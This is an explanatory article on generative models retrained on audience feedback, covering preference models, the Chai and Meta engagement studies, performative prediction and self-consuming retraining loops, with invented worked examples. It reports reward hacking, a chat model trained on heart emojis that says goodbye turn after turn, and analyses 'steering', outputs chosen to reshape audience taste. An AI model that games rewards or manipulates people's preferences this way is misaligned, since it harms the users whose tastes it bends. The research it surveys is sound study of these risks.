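# Generative models that change the audience tastes they are trained to satisfy

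## How audience response trains a creative model

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, music or video after training on large collections of existing work. Developers train many of these models further by having people judge the output and adjusting the model toward what those people prefer. Sometimes the judges are the people who read the stories or play the songs. This creates a loop in which the audience's response to one version's works becomes training data for the next version, which produces works to match. Exposure to the works may also change what the audience likes, which makes its response hard to use as a standard for judging the model.

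Suppose a company runs a story generator, readers rate each story from one to five stars, and the company retrains the generator on those ratings every month. The average rating rises from 3.9 in January to 4.2 in December. The stories may have improved, or the readership may have changed because bored readers cancelled and fans brought their friends. Or the same readers may have stayed all year and come to like the kind of story the generator produces.

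A rise in the average rating doesn't show whether dissatisfied readers left, tastes changed, or the stories improved. Suppose that in January 60% of readers enjoy the generator's brisk, neatly resolved stories and rate them 4.5, while the other 40% rate them 3.0, for an average of 3.9. If enough of the second group cancel that the split becomes 80 to 20, the average rises to 4.2 even though no reader has changed their opinion. The average also rises to 4.2 if everyone stays and the second group warms to the style, rating the stories 3.75, or if better stories raise every reader's rating by 0.3.

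In symbols, the average rating is

$$\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i \, u_i(c)$$

where $c$ stands for the works, $w_i$ for reader $i$'s share of the ratings and $u_i$ for how much that reader likes what they read. The company hopes that training improves $c$. A change in who is in the audience moves the $w_i$, and statisticians call it covariate shift. A change in what given members of the audience like moves the $u_i$, and this is concept shift.

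Here, taste means what a person would like or choose among works at a given time. It is distinct from what reaches them and what they click. If the front page offers only ghost stories, a reader may open five of them without having a taste for ghost stories.

### From response to reward

The steps are much the same in any medium. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind music system built from MusicLM, a model that turns a written description into music. The researchers put MusicLM on a public website, where users typed a prompt, received two 20-second clips and could award a trophy to one of them. The researchers didn't tell users what deserved a trophy, because that would have pushed them toward particular musical attributes. They kept only the votes of users who had played both clips, which left 300,000 pairs.

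Next comes the preference model: a model trained on human choices to predict which of several works people will prefer. (Most papers say "reward model". *TuneJury* (2026), which presents an open one for music fitted to about 17,500 human-rated pairs, uses the term in this sense.) It takes in a work and returns a score $r$. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

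$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Fitting adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The preference model of Cideron and colleagues picked the users' favourite in 60% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 50% expected by chance. When members of the team judged 156 of the pairs themselves, they also agreed with the users 60% of the time. Agreement in a well-known set of judgements about text summaries was higher, at an estimated 73–77%. People differ a great deal about music, and a single score for everybody averages over those differences.

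In the third step the generator produces works, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring works more probable. Pushed hard enough, this turns up oddities that happen to score well, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the generator in training, $\pi_0$ is the generator before this training, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the output probabilities of $\pi$ have moved from those of $\pi_0$. A large $\beta$ keeps $\pi$ close to $\pi_0$. No listener takes part in this step, because the generator is trained against a fixed summary of votes that people cast earlier. In the Google DeepMind study, human raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner.

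The loop closes when developers release the tuned model and collect new votes on its works. These votes come from people who may have spent months with the model's predecessors. Cideron and colleagues argued for continuing to collect feedback after release, though the 300,000 votes they used were all on clips by the original MusicLM.

A developer can also train a model on expert judgements instead of audience response. For the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), music experts ranked candidate songs for about 500 prompts, which yielded roughly 2,000 pairs. The developers then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the generator directly on these pairs, without a separate preference model. A change in public taste can reach a model by this route only if the experts' preferences also change and somebody asks them for new rankings.

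### Ratings, engagement and sales

The audience responses used to train a creative model include ratings, choices, likes, listening or reading time, returns and sales, which are very different kinds of evidence about taste. *Personalized Generation In Large Model Era* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of generators that adapt to individual users, lists searches, clicks, likes, comments, views, shares and purchases among the behaviours these systems use.

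Explicit ratings come closest to asking people whether they liked the work, but few people give them, and those who do rate generously. Engagement (clicks, time spent, return visits) is plentiful, but people keep reading for many reasons besides enjoyment. A sale is a stronger signal because the buyer spends money, but sales are rare and depend on price and need as well as on the work.

Chai Research, whose app lets people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, ran an early test of these differences. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a preference model to choose among candidate replies from a language model fine-tuned on novels and other literature. It usually chose from four candidates, and the user saw only the chosen reply. This method, called best-of-N selection, does not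 change the language model's weights. The researchers built several versions of the preference model, each using a different definition of success.

Star ratings were a poor training signal. The app asked for a rating on 5% of replies, and 84.3% of the ratings were the full four stars. A preference model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well within the margin of error. Predicting users' behaviour worked much better. In a thirty-day test, a preference model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation raised conversation length by 23.6% and retention, the share of users who came back on day thirty, by 12.1%. One that predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another raised length by only 3.6% but retention by 24.7%. A team comparing these two models on conversation length alone would have chosen the one that retained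 fewer users. Combining both signals gave the best retention, 30.3% above the baseline.

Irvine and colleagues planned future work on a "data fly-wheel", in which they would retrain the generator and the preference model in turn on the latest conversations.

### Generators trained on real responses

Meta changed the generator itself, a step that Chai had postponed. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chat model on the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users left a heart on only about one message in a thousand, but the researchers chose this signal because new users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. The correlation was stronger than for a thumbs-up. They trained a preference model on a million examples and used a weighted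 combination of its scores and those of two other models, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on experts' judgements.

Then they randomly assigned live users to three versions. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the share of messages that received a heart was 9.7% higher than in the version without that reward. With a weight of 0.3, it was 28% higher, rising from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness, as the expert-trained model scored it, fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one.

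The strongest version also said goodbye more often, sometimes turn after turn. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average to earn one. This is reward hacking, the exploitation of features that go along with reward without making the reply any better. Messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% of the total, but they probably explain little of the 28%. If the ratio in the training data held in the live test, the extra goodbyes account for about two of the 28 percentage points. The tone changed more visibly, becoming "more positive and bubbly".

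Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, which largely rules out a different readership as the explanation. But users given the bubblier model may have come to like bubbliness during the test rather than having liked it all along.

Meta has also published a case from advertising, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025). Advertisers often run the same advert with several texts to see which draws more clicks, and the researchers turned these results into preference pairs. Only the wording differs, so each pair isolates the effect of the text. The researchers would rather have used purchases, which are closer to what advertisers want, but purchases were too sparse and noisy. They trained a preference model on the pairs, used it to train a language model, and tested the language model over ten weeks in 2024 on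 nearly 35,000 advertisers. Its click-through rate was 6.7% higher than that of a model that only imitated good adverts, or roughly 3.3% of views against 3.1%.

That system was trained once, on old records. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of machine-written adverts back into training, which they think would help a model adapt to new trends and perhaps discover some. Viewers may find it hard to tell whether a model discovered a trend by testing adverts on millions of people or started the trend itself.

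### Generators trained on predicted responses

A developer can train a model on a platform's audience without running the platform, by using public records of who shared what to simulate that audience. In *Designed to Spread*, Qian, Lei and colleagues (2025) gathered about 12 million posts from X users who discuss recent films or the Paris Olympics, and fitted a network that predicts whether one user will repost or reply to a message after seeing it from another. A second network learned, through reinforcement learning, how to edit a message to increase its predicted spread while keeping its meaning close to the original. This network chooses levels for features such as emotion, practical value and storytelling, and GPT-4 rewrites the message accordingly.

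Predicted spread rose by 20.7% for text and 11.2% for images. But the same predictor supplied the reward and measured the result, and the test used the 40 lowest-scoring of 200 sampled messages, which left plenty of room for improvement. Trying random edits and keeping the best one raised predicted spread for text by 17.9%. Better evidence comes from a study in which 100 users of X said they would rather share the rewritten version in 62.4% of pairs. That study still measures only what people say they would share when they see two versions side by side on a survey site.

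*From Latent Influence to Language* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, no longer uses hand-designed controls. The method first searches a space of numerical features for the kind of post that the predictor rates as likely to spread furthest, with a penalty for moving away from the region where real posts lie. A language model then describes that kind of post in words, and other models rewrite the text and generate the picture to match. The search starts from several different posts because an audience has several clusters of interest, and a search from a single post would find only one.

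Both systems treat the audience as fixed. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not account for changes in the audience over time. Their system represents each user by the average of the posts that the user has written or shared. If the rewritten posts circulated and somebody refitted the predictor a year later, the average for each user who had shared them would include those posts, and the predictor would treat the machine's style as part of the audience's taste.

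### What Suno has disclosed

The AI music service Suno offers a recent example with its v6 models, released in September 2026. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), chief product officer Jack Brody said that Suno trained v6 on licensed music and user data, and carried over what it had learned about preferences from earlier models. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Brody speaks of "how we tune them based on preferences". The Rundown's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* adds that the preference signals excluded audio uploaded by users. In *Introducing v6* (2026), chief executive Shulman credits feedback from artists and the community and mentions weekly writing camps with musicians.

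These remarks suggest a feedback loop that has run at least once, in which preferences gathered on one generation of models shaped the next. They do not describe the method, and Brody declined to give specifics when asked about it for Engadget's article *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*. His public remarks leave open which actions count as a preference, whether a preference model mediates between the listener and the generator, and how often the cycle repeats. These omissions matter because more than 100 million people have used Suno, by the company's count.

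### Drift and steering

Drift is a change of taste caused by exposure to a model's works, whether or not training rewards that change. Suppose the story generator's readers used to be indifferent to cliffhangers and now love them. If the generator produced cliffhangers because they already scored a little better than other endings, and the readers got used to them, this change in taste is drift.

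Steering means producing works because they will change the audience's tastes in a way that raises later reward. A steering generator would produce cliffhangers even while they scored worse than the alternatives, because readers who have finished ten such stories rate the eleventh more highly, and these later gains would outweigh the early losses.

Drift and steering can look identical from the outside, since in both cases readers end up loving cliffhangers and ratings rise. A survey that tracked readers' taste could establish drift. Establishing steering would require showing that the training process gave early stories credit for later ratings, or that the trained generator gives up reward now to make the audience easier to please later.

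Each system above has only part of the feedback loop. Chai's system had live users but did not update the generator's weights, Meta's advertising model learned from a single batch of old records, and the systems for posts on X used a predicted audience that could not change. Which parts must be in place before a model can gain from an audience that has become easier to please?

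## Performative prediction: models that change the data they learn from

A model's predictions can change the data it learns from, although most machine learning assumes they cannot. The assumption holds for a rain forecast but fails for a bank's model of who will default on a loan, because the bank charges higher interest to customers the model rates as risky, and the higher payments make default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quiet side road and congests it.

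Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction and formalized it mathematically in 2020. (Philosophers of language call "I promise" a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.) *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that grew from their 2020 paper. The theory is about predictors, such as credit scores, so it applies to the preference model that trains a story generator rather than to the generator itself. It also distinguishes a model that only keeps up with a changing audience from one that accounts for its own influence, a distinction close to the one between drift and steering.

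### Stable points and optimal points

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings. Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once a developer has deployed the model with those settings, and they call $D$ the distribution map. For a story generator, $D(\theta)$ would describe the ratings that arrive after readers have got used to the stories that $\theta$ produces. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

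$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of data, such as a story with its rating, and $\ell$ is the loss, which is high when the model does badly. Because $\theta$ appears twice, a developer can lower this risk either by fitting the data better or by making the data easier to fit.

Retraining only does the fitting. The developer deploys the current model $\theta_t$, collects the data that result, and takes them as given when choosing the next model:

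$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

If this step returns the same model, that model is performatively stable, which means it fits the data it produces as well as any model could. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the candidates when each is evaluated on the data it would produce.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Once the optimal model is deployed, another model may fit the resulting data better. The developer rejects that other model because deploying it would change the data for the worse. Economists study the same structure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond.

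Finding an optimal model is also harder than finding a stable one. A developer can check stability by refitting a model on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other candidate would have produced. Retraining doesn't provide that information, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that the stable models it leads to can have very poor performative risk.

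Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to a single stable point when

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma} < 1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The smoothness $L$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change (the full definition also covers changes in the model). The strong convexity $\gamma$ is how steeply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the model move less when the data change. If the ratio $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is 0.4, each round of retraining leaves at most 40% of the remaining distance to the stable point.

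### A worked example: demanding stories

The following example is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers describe no real audience.

A story generator has a single dial, $\theta$, for how demanding its stories are. At 0 they ask nothing of the reader, and at 1 they are as demanding as the books that the readers grew up with. The readers' taste $m$ is the level they like best. It starts at 1, and once they have got used to the generator's stories it becomes

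$$m = 0.5 + 0.5\,\theta$$

so half of their taste stays where it was and half follows what they read. The loss is

$$\ell = (\theta - m)^2 + 0.25\,\theta^2$$

The first term measures how far the stories are from the readers' taste. The second represents the added difficulty of writing demanding stories well.

Suppose the developer first fits the generator to the original taste of 1. The best setting is 0.8, slightly below what readers want, because of the difficulty term. Readers get used to these stories, and their taste falls to 0.9. The best setting for any taste $m$ is $m/1.25$, so the next version is set to 0.72. Taste then falls to 0.86 and the following version is set to 0.688. Eventually the setting settles at about 0.67 and taste at about 0.83. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $L$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 2.5, so the ratio $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is 0.4, and each step is 40% as long as the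 one before.

A developer who knows how taste responds can put the formula for $m$ into the loss before minimising it:

$$(\theta - 0.5 - 0.5\,\theta)^2 + 0.25\,\theta^2 = 0.25\,(1-\theta)^2 + 0.25\,\theta^2$$

The minimum is at 0.5, and taste settles at 0.75.

| How the developer sets the generator | $\theta$ | Resulting taste | Loss by current taste | Loss by original taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
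| Fits it once to the original taste | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.170 | 0.200 |
| Retrains it until it is stable | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.139 | 0.222 |
| Allows for its influence on taste | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |

From each row to the next, the generator gets better by readers' current tastes but worse by the tastes they started with. A developer who looks only at this month's ratings sees the improvement but not the decline.

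Retraining alone lowered taste from 1 to 0.83. The developer didn't intend this drift, which came from repeatedly choosing the setting that best suited the readers' current taste. The further fall to 0.75 is steering, because the developer chose a setting of 0.5 for its effect on taste. With taste at 0.75, a setting of 0.6 would suit these readers better, cutting the loss from 0.125 to 0.113. But they would then get used to slightly more demanding stories, their taste would rise to 0.8, and the loss would climb to 0.130. A developer who anticipates this keeps the setting at 0.5 and gives up the immediate gain.

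The steering generator also matches its readers' current taste worst. The gap between story and taste is 0.10 in the top row, 0.17 in the middle row and 0.25 in the bottom row, so the whole improvement comes from the difficulty term. Who benefits depends on what that term represents. If it represents clumsy passages that readers notice, the steering generator's readers are better off by their own current standards. If it represents the company's production costs, only the company gains, and its readers get stories further from their current taste than either of the other generators would give them.

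### What the result depends on

Without the difficulty term, the effect disappears. The loss becomes $(\theta - m)^2$, and all three methods choose 1, where stories and taste match exactly and the loss is zero. Taste is as malleable as before, but changing it brings no benefit, because an audience that likes easy stories is no easier to satisfy than one that likes hard stories. A developer gains from changing the audience only if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others or bring in more revenue.

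The three generators differ more when the works influence taste more strongly. Let $k$ be the share of taste that follows the works, so that $m = (1-k) + k\theta$. At $k = 0.1$ the generators are at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76, and allowing for influence lowers the loss by only about 0.001 compared with fitting once. At $k = 0.5$ it lowers the loss by 0.045. At $k = 0.9$ the generators are at 0.80, 0.29 and 0.04, and the steering developer's stories require almost no effort from the audience.

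Audience tastes could also move away from what the generator produces. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works on performative prediction, distinguishes self-fulfilling feedback, in which a model's predictions produce more of the predicted outcome, from self-negating feedback, in which they produce less. Readers who tire of easy stories and begin to want harder ones give self-negating feedback. If $m = 1.5 - 0.5\,\theta$, retraining settles at 0.86 and a developer who anticipates the effect chooses 0.90, so steering makes the stories more demanding. The pessimistic result in the table therefore depends on the empirical claim that people come to like what they are given.

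The example also assumes that readers have no memory. In the basic theory, the environment responds to each model as if it were the first one deployed, so a reader who spent ten years with difficult fiction ends up with the same taste as one who never read any. Later versions drop this assumption. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a stateful form in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. This form suits taste better because it lets habits build up slowly and outlast the works that formed them.

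Rodemann and colleagues also separate the people whose data train a model from the wider population it will eventually serve. In the worst case, they find, the sample fulfils the model's predictions while the population negates them. A story service that learns only from its subscribers faces a mild form of this problem. The third generator has a loss of 0.125 on its subscribers, whose taste is 0.75, and a loss of 0.313 on a newcomer whose taste is still 1. The company could not detect this difference from its subscribers' ratings.

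### When the influence is strong

The original convergence result covers only models whose influence is small relative to the curvature of the loss. A service that supplies most of what somebody reads may not meet that condition. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, one of the newest results in the field, deals with the case of strong influence. Hardt, who was also one of Perdomo's co-authors, assumes that the outcome has some component that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of a video, and calls it the stable signal. If the average outcome is $s + bf$, where $s$ is the stable signal, $f$ the model's prediction and $b$ the strength of its influence, then retraining with squared error and a penalty $\delta f^2$ gives

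$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1 + \delta}$$

This converges whenever $|b|$ is less than $1 + \delta$. A developer can meet that condition by making the penalty large enough, however strong the influence. In Hardt's example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on the display ranking and 10% on the quality of the item. Repeated retraining should still eventually rank items by quality.

This guarantee covers the direction of the stable signal but not its size, which makes it less reassuring for creative models. Retraining preserves, in Hardt's words, "the ranking of alternatives according to the stable signal", which is enough for a platform that only has to put the better video above the worse one. The story example has exactly the form of Hardt's equation, with $s = 0.5$, $b = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.25$, but the question there is how demanding the stories are, which depends on the signal's size.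 A larger penalty makes retraining settle faster but at a lower level. With $\delta = 1$, it would settle at 0.33.

The same mathematics can also detect the influence, and Hardt shows that three consecutive models are enough to recover both $b$ and $s$. The first three story generators are at 0.8, 0.72 and 0.688. The second change is 0.4 times the first, and multiplying by 1.25 gives the influence, 0.5. The fixed part of taste is then $1.25 \times (0.72 - 0.4 \times 0.8) = 0.5$, and the level at which stories and taste would settle without the difficulty term is $0.5/(1 - 0.5) = 1$, the original taste. A developer could calculate this without surveying readers. However, the method works only if the influence is constant and nothing else changes taste in the meantime. For example, a hit television series that sent readers looking for long, difficult novels would make the estimate wrong.

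### Performative power

How much can a company move its audience? Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure, which they meant for competition regulators as well as for machine learning:

$$P = \max_{a} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i,\, z_i^{a})\big]$$

For each user $i$, $z_i$ is the data about them now, $z_i^{a}$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $a$, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. The formula averages that distance over all $n$ users and takes the largest average that any of the firm's possible actions could produce. If readers start with a taste of 1 and the story company can choose any setting from 0 to 1, it changes taste most by publishing stories at 0. This lowers taste to 0.5, so the company's performative power over taste is 0.5.

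The paper contrasts learning, in which a firm does the best it can on data it already has, with steering, in which it also moves people toward data it would prefer. The gain from steering is at most $4 L_z P$, where $L_z$ is how fast the loss can change as the data change and $P$ is the firm's performative power. A firm with almost no power therefore has almost nothing to gain. For firms with more power, the bound is not very informative. In the story example it is 4, while the actual gain over a generator fitted once is 0.045. High performative power shows that a firm could move its users, but not whether it would benefit from doing so. Without the difficulty term in the example, the company's power over taste would still be 0.5, but its gain from steering would be zero.

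Competition reduces this power. Hardt and colleagues analyse a market in which each user picks one of several identical firms at random. As the number of firms grows, each firm's influence shrinks toward zero, and the market approaches the stable point that a single firm would reach by retraining. If the firms collude, they choose the monopolist's optimum. In the story example, the setting is 0.5 for one company, 0.6 for two, about 0.66 for ten, and 0.67 in the limit. In that limit, no single company can profit from making readers easier to please, but readers' taste still drifts to 0.83 because everything they read comes from companies that retrain on their ratings.

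The paper's other findings on competition come from a model in which people deliberately change themselves to get a better decision, as an applicant might polish a CV. In that model, personalisation raises a firm's power to its maximum, good alternatives elsewhere lower it, and two perfectly interchangeable firms can be enough to reduce it to zero. People rarely decide to acquire a taste, so these results are at most suggestive about audiences.

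To measure a real platform's power, Hardt and colleagues propose using studies of what happens when a platform swaps the items in its first and second display positions. The resulting change in what people consume sets a minimum for the platform's power over consumption, but not for its power over taste. A listener may play whatever is at the top of the page every morning for a year and still prefer the same music as before. To measure power over taste, a researcher would have to let $z_i$ record what each person chooses when the placement is neutral.

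### Treating the preference model as the predictor

Applying the theory to a generator requires identifying the predictor. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) identifies it as the preference model for language models trained in repeated rounds of human feedback. A change in the preference model's scores changes what the generator learns to write, and therefore which texts people vote on next. A preference model is stable if a developer can train the generator against it, collect votes on the new texts, refit, and get the same preference model back.

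Taste cannot change in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, because a large model with fixed preferences stands in for the human voters through all four rounds. The texts change, but the verdict on any pair of them stays the same. Using this theory to study taste requires the further assumption that exposure changes how people vote. For example, readers might split 60 to 40 on a pair of stories in January and 40 to 60 in December. Such changes would affect the practical advice to pool votes from all rounds, which gave the best results in the experiments. Old votes simply add data when taste is fixed, but if taste changes they also record what people used to like, so pooling them holds the preference model closer to the earlier taste.

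The convergence condition, that a small change in the predictor causes only a small change in the data, probably fails here as well. Wolf and colleagues point out that under reinforcement learning, a slight change in the scores can make the generator write very differently. Retraining may still settle, but convergence at the promised rate is no longer guaranteed. The story example moves smoothly from 0.8 to 0.67 because the generator's setting changes gradually, whereas a real generator might jump from one genre to another.

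The result also depends on whose loss is minimised. Developers fit a preference model to be accurate. A developer who cared only about accuracy, and took into account the model's influence on the audience, would steer toward an audience whose votes are easy to predict. That audience might agree about everything, and it needn't be easy to please. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that a loss in this framework can reward favourable outcomes as well as accurate predictions. The story example uses this option, with a loss that the generator and the preference model share and that includes how well the audience receives the works.

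Accuracy is a poor measure of the feedback loop's outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass very strict calibration tests and still have the highest possible performative risk. Passing these tests means that its predictions match the outcomes on average across many groups of cases. A preference model that predicts this month's votes almost perfectly may have helped make the audience vote that way.

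Researchers have since extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where a policy (the rule by which a system acts, here the generator) changes both its surroundings and its rewards. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that all earlier methods aimed at stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and offers a method for reaching the optimal one. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that convergence to an optimal policy needs extra conditions, because optimality is more demanding than stability. Researchers in this area treat the optimal policy as the goal and the stable one as a compromise. When the surroundings include people's tastes, a developer may have reason to prefer the stable policy, because in the story example the optimal generator serves the original readers worst.

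## What happens when model output and audience taste move together

The story generator in the last section had one dial, which its developer refitted to readers' ratings. A developer can also let users pick the outputs they like and train the next model to imitate those picks, without any ratings or preference model. The image service Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. JourneyDB, a public dataset for training image models, keeps only the enlarged pictures.

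*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) derives the effect of this kind of repeated retraining if users' taste stays fixed.

### Selection when taste is fixed

Each user sees $K$ outputs of the current model and picks one. The chance of picking $x_k$ is

$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where $r(x)$ is how much users like $x$. With two outputs this is the Bradley–Terry rule. Let $p_t(x)$ be the share of the model's output that consists of $x$ in round $t$. If the choice set is very large and the next model imitates the picks perfectly, then

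$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Works that users like more than average gain share, and the others lose it. After $t$ rounds, each work's original share has been multiplied by $e^{t\,r(x)}$ and rescaled so that the shares add up to one. The resulting distribution also maximises the reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty of weight $1/t$. Ten rounds of imitating users' picks therefore have the same effect as optimising their reward with a penalty weight of 0.1, although the developer never wrote down a reward.

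For smaller choice sets, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The model improves fastest when users like some of its outputs much more than others, but these differences shrink as it improves. Eventually only the best-liked works remain, and even works that users like slightly less disappear. Selection also cannot add works that the first model never produced.

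Selection can also favour things nobody intended. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. They selected outputs by a classifier's confidence in them, regardless of class. Its confidence was higher for some classes than others, so the mix of classes became steadily more uneven.

Adding two real photographs for every selected output prevented this. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The photographs are reference data, a fixed set of works from outside the loop that goes into every round of retraining. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from its reference data, but it applies only if selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, which is less than a quarter for a service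 that offers four pictures at a time.

### Letting taste move

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) adds a changing audience to this process. It describes each work by a list of features $\varphi(x)$, such as its style or subject, scaled to length one. A second list, $w_t$, describes the audience's taste for those features in round $t$. The audience likes a work more when the two lists match more closely, as measured by their inner product, $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$.

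Users choose by the same rule as before, except that a sharpness $\tau$ multiplies the liking, so the chance of picking a work is proportional to $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$. At a sharpness near zero users pick almost at random, and at a high sharpness they nearly always pick their favourite. The developer then retrains on a mixture of picks and reference data:

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

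Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix of works in the reference data. $H_t(x)$ is how often users pick $x$ relative to chance. For a very large choice set, $H_t(x)$ is $e^{\tau r_t(x)}$ divided by its average over all outputs.

Finally, taste moves toward the new model's output:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

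where $\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$ is the average of the features across the new output, and $\beta$ (no relation to the penalty weight in the first section) is the speed at which taste adapts. At $\beta = 0.5$, taste moves halfway to the average output every round.

Wei and colleagues look for equilibria, where neither the model nor the audience's taste changes. These resemble performatively stable points. If the developer uses no reference data, any mixture of items that the audience likes unequally is unstable, because the better-liked items gain share. But a model that produces only one item is stable if the audience's taste has moved to match that item. This can happen with any item, so a system with ten items has ten such equilibria.

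Which equilibrium the system reaches depends on where it starts. Wei and colleagues prove that once one item makes up nearly all the output and users' taste is close to it, the shares of the other items shrink toward zero at a steady rate. For items with no features in common, this guarantee requires a starting share above 87.5%. The guarantee does not hold if two items have identical features, because users then have no reason to prefer either. So if the features describe only style, the model can narrow to a single style while still producing many different works in it.

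### A two-item example

The following example applies these equations to invented numbers. A model produces two kinds of story, A and B, with no features in common. The sharpness is 1, the choice set is very large, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the developer uses no reference data. At the start, 55% of the output is A, but the audience slightly prefers B, with a taste of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B.

In the first round, the weight of A is $0.55 \times e^{0.45} = 0.863$ and the weight of B is $0.45 \times e^{0.55} = 0.780$. A's new share is $0.863/(0.863 + 0.780) = 0.525$. Taste for A then moves halfway from 0.45 to 0.525, reaching 0.488. Repeating these two steps gives the last two columns of the table. The second column shows what happens if taste stays at its starting values.

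| Round | Share of A, fixed taste | Share of A, moving taste | Moving taste for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.450 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.521 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.519 |
| 6 | 0.401 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.310 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
| 15 | 0.214 | 0.962 | 0.913 |

With fixed taste, B replaces A, which falls below 1% of the output by round 48. With moving taste, A's share falls for two rounds, but the audience gets used to A faster than its picks can remove A from the output. Taste for A passes 0.5 in round 2. From then on, users pick A because they prefer it, and the story they originally liked less comes to dominate the output.

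B loses here even though the audience initially prefers it. Wei and colleagues suggest in their introduction that any item the audience currently prefers, even slightly, will eventually dominate, which is true if taste is fixed. When taste adapts, the outcome depends on how fast it does so. From the same starting point, B still wins at $\beta = 0.3$, but A wins at $\beta = 0.4$.

The audience's average liking for what it reads starts at 0.495 and approaches 1 as A takes over, so the service would look like a great success to the developer. But a service that offers only A scores 0.45 by the audience's original taste, worse than the mixture it began with.

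All of this is drift, because the retraining equation copies the latest picks and has no term for future liking. A therefore gets no credit in the early rounds for the taste it will create. It wins because it started with a larger share of the output and the audience adapted quickly.

### When some of the selectors are hostile

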